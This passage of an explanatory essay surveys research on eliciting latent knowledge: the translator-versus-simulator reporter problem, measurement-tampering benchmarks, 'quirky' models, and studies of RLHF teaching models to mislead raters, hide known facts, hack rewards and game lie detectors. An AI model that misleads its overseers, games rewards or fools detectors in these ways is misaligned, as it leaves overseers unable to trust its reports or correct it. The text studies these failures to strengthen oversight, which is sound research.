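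Suppose the overseer labels 1,000 training questions and gets them all right. The reporter then faces 100 new questions, and the overseer would be wrong about 20 of them. If the predictor has the relevant information every time, the results are:

| Questions | Translator's correct answers | Simulator's correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 training questions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 80 new questions the overseer would get right | 80 | 80 |
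| 20 new questions the overseer would get wrong | 20 | 0 |

The translator and the simulator have the same loss in training, so the labels don't favor either one. Another 1,000 questions of the same kind wouldn't change this. Mistakes in the labels would favor the simulator. If the overseer had answered 10 of the 1,000 training questions wrongly, the simulator would still match all 1,000 labels, but the translator would match only 990.

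The problem requires a predictor with knowledge that the overseer lacks. If the predictor has no representation of the fake diamond, much as the orbit network seemed to have none of gravity, the translator has no knowledge of the fake to translate. The problem does not require the AI to have a utility function, because the predictor only predicts, neither reporter needs a goal, and a person could do the search by hand, trying actions and keeping those whose videos look good.

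Eliciting latent knowledge is also a narrower task than solving the pointers problem. Christiano and colleagues restrict it to questions with clear answers about the world, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* assumes that each question refers unambiguously to a variable in a language that the developers and the AI share. It also raises the question of what an honest answer would be if the variable matched nothing in the AI's model. A reporter that always told us correctly whether the diamond was in the room might still have no good answer about whether the ghosts were happy.

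### Trying to favour the translator

Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work however capable the AI became, so they rejected a proposal once they found one plausible case where it would fail. In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels what really happened. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would get some of these cases wrong. A reporter that simulates someone checking for every trick a person could think of would get them right, but would still miss a trick that relied on physics nobody knows.

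AI assistants might teach people that physics. Christiano and colleagues object that, even if the assistants were honest, training a network might be a much more efficient way to acquire knowledge than any process that ends in human understanding. People could also adopt whichever model of the world a computer search found to be the best predictor. In the worst case, that model would contain no variable for "diamond", and the people who adopted it would have an ontological crisis of their own. They could predict the video but couldn't say whether the diamond was safe.

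Designers could instead penalise internal complexity, which should favour the translator over the simulator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only a dictionary between two models. However, the dictionary may grow with the predictor. If the simulator takes a million parameters and the translator takes 100 for each of the predictor's variables, the translator is simpler only while the predictor has fewer than 10,000 variables.

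A penalty on computing time is more promising, because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. Christiano and colleagues found a possible counterexample to this approach too, but could not rule out that well-chosen training questions would give the translator a lasting advantage.

These counterexamples show that the methods aren't guaranteed to work, but not how often they would fail. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* similarly proves that a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents can't be certain to produce an honest one, even if every evaluation during training is correct. The proof doesn't rule out that such a strategy would usually work. It also doesn't cover strategies that favour honest agents for some other reason, and the paper suggests experiments that use evidence from inside the network as feedback.

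### Experiments with known answers

To measure how well a method finds hidden knowledge, researchers need cases in which they know the truth and the method doesn't. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) provides four sets of such cases. One set represents the vault as short Python programs. Each program puts a diamond object in a list, a "robber" and a "protector" run code, and three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description contains "Diamond". In one program, the protector rewrites the shine and description measurements so that they always give the result expected for a diamond. The robber then replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock.

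The training data included 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements were always accurate, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10% of the untrusted programs, all three measurements indicated a diamond that wasn't there. The detection methods could use the measurements but not the truth. Roger and colleagues scored each method by its AUC for telling real diamonds from fake ones.

One method uses failed tampering to detect successful tampering. If two measurements indicate a diamond and the third doesn't, something has probably interfered with them. The researchers trained a probe to recognise these inconsistent cases, then used it to look for tampering where all the measurements agreed. This was one of four methods that beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs, and it did best on a set of stories about an AI that might fake its profits. On the stories, however, a probe trained only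 on trusted examples tended to rate the fakes above the real successes. On a set of programs that could pass their tests and still be wrong, no method did nearly as well as a probe trained on the true answers.

The results suggest that measurements can contain information about the truth beyond their face value, but that the useful clues differ between tasks. They don't show that a network would learn to tamper with measurements, because the researchers wrote or generated the tampering themselves.

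In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, which made 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained Bob. In the addition dataset, models given Bob's name accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high, as in 23 + 45 = 78.

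The researchers trained linear probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. The training labels fit both a probe that tracks the correct answer and one that tracks what the model is about to say, which is the same ambiguity as between the two reporters. Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's false output. The best method had an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained to follow Bob and 0.87 for one trained on Alice's hard questions. It therefore recovered about 75% of the gap between those two probes, and 89% when the new questions were no harder than the training ones.

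This is the most encouraging of the early results, but the conditions were favourable. Fine-tuning had taught the models the correct answers, and Bob's mistakes followed simple rules. The probe also had to distinguish the truth only from the model's own output. In the vault, a probe would have to distinguish the truth from what the overseer would believe, which a capable predictor might represent just as clearly.

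### Do models learn to persuade their raters?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for the problem in ordinary training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to imitate human ratings, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Wen and colleagues therefore distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a person approves it, and the reward that training uses.

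In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on ratings of such arguments and one on general preferences from a public website where users compare chatbots. In the other task, a model wrote programs and earned a reward if they passed the two simplest tests. The researchers then paid 35 people to judge answers within three minutes and 10 computing or engineering students to judge programs within ten minutes. They compared these judgements with the known correct answers.

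| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, specialised reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and produced incorrect programs that were harder to read. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the human judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

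These figures are much weaker evidence than they appear. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that the reward models were never given the story. The language model was given only the beginning, and by their estimate about 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The model therefore had little opportunity to learn to answer correctly, and when they reran the experiment, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

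They then repeated the training with the general reward model, the full stories and a newer language model that could read them. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and it no longer fell as the reward rose. When they removed the restored text but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it still didn't fall as the reward rose. They repeated only this setting, out of three, and did not rerun the human study. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and question only how much this experiment reveals about it.

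The flaw resembles the vault example because the overseer's stand-in had no access to the one thing that determined whether an answer was right. The original experiment is therefore better evidence about training with a nearly blind overseer than about ordinary RLHF.

Wen and colleagues also tried a probe that had detected planted bad behaviour in another model almost perfectly. On their own models, it did little better than chance. One possible reason is that the models didn't represent their outputs as wrong, in which case the probe had no latent knowledge to find.

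### Newer work on hidden knowledge and flawed rewards

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) studied models that use a fact while denying that they know it. One model wrote replies that suited a female user but, when asked, denied knowing that the user was female. The most effective way to uncover such secrets was to write the opening words of the model's reply and let the model continue, which revealed the secret without access to activations. This is good news for auditing, although the researchers had planted these secrets and each was easy to put into words.

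Another approach, introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), uses no human labels. It searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. A method like this could help when people are poor judges. On one task in the paper, pretrained models far surpassed people, whose labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate.

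The paper also includes a task designed to make the method fail. The researchers imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem singles out the sun. This is an important limit for the pointers problem, because a model can't know an unusual preference that nobody has expressed, even if it knows more than we do about what is true.

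The main alternative to unsupervised elicitation is still to train a model on easy questions and hope that it answers hard ones honestly. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that both approaches have done well on a variety of datasets, but that it is unclear whether they would do as well on real tasks beyond human ability.

Research on reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the intended task, continues to find gaps between reward and task performance. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small model was trained to answer questions about charts with a reward that checked only the format of its answers. The reward grew by a factor of 4.7 while accuracy grew by a factor of only 1.1, so an overseer who saw only the reward would have thought training was going much better than it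 was.

An overseer could add a lie detector to the training signal, but the model may learn to satisfy the detector as well. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a small model that began nearly every response with "Unfortunately", usually followed by a phrase like "I must inform you". Many of these responses were truthful, but the paper suggests that the model had found a style that earned high rewards whatever it said. Larger models in the same family had weaker habits, and the effect was mild in another family.

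### When imperfect oversight is good enough

Flawed ratings can still teach the right behaviour if doing the task well is the easiest way to get a high rating. The corrected story experiment is direct evidence for this. Its reward model was trained on general human preferences, not on correct answers about stories, yet accuracy rose by 23 percentage points once both models were given the text. This was a single setting in which the text contained the answers. The result supports the claim that ordinary ratings can be good enough when the overseer has the relevant information, but it doesn't show what happens when the overseer lacks it.

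Developers can sometimes avoid relying on the overseer's estimate by checking the result. This reply has the most experimental support. When Wen and colleagues used correctness as the reward, the models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* reports that rewards that took the answer into account produced 0.724 to 0.769 units of accuracy per unit of reward, compared with 0.172 for the format-only reward. In some settings with answer-based rewards, however, the gains still came disproportionately from responses that exploited the reward.

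Using a check still leaves the problem of choosing the right test. As Roger and colleagues point out, a model that earns reward by passing tests might alter the tests. Some checks are also human judgements made under better conditions. The correct answers about the stories, for example, came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a friend is happy, though the woman would probably learn more from spending more time with him than from another photograph.

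The remaining reply is to help the overseer, which Demski called amplification. An AI assistant might find errors, break a task into parts that a person can check, or argue against another AI in a debate. Mallen and colleagues cite initial experiments where assisted oversight showed promise, but Wen and colleagues observe that most work of this kind had not been tested on subtle, misleading errors. There is less evidence here than for checkable tasks.

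An assistant can be useful without being more accurate than the overseer. Mallen and colleagues make this point about probes, which can help if their mistakes differ from everyone else's. Suppose an overseer misses 20% of thefts from the vault, and so does a probe. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. But if the probe has learned to simulate the overseer, it misses the same thefts, and together they still miss 20%.
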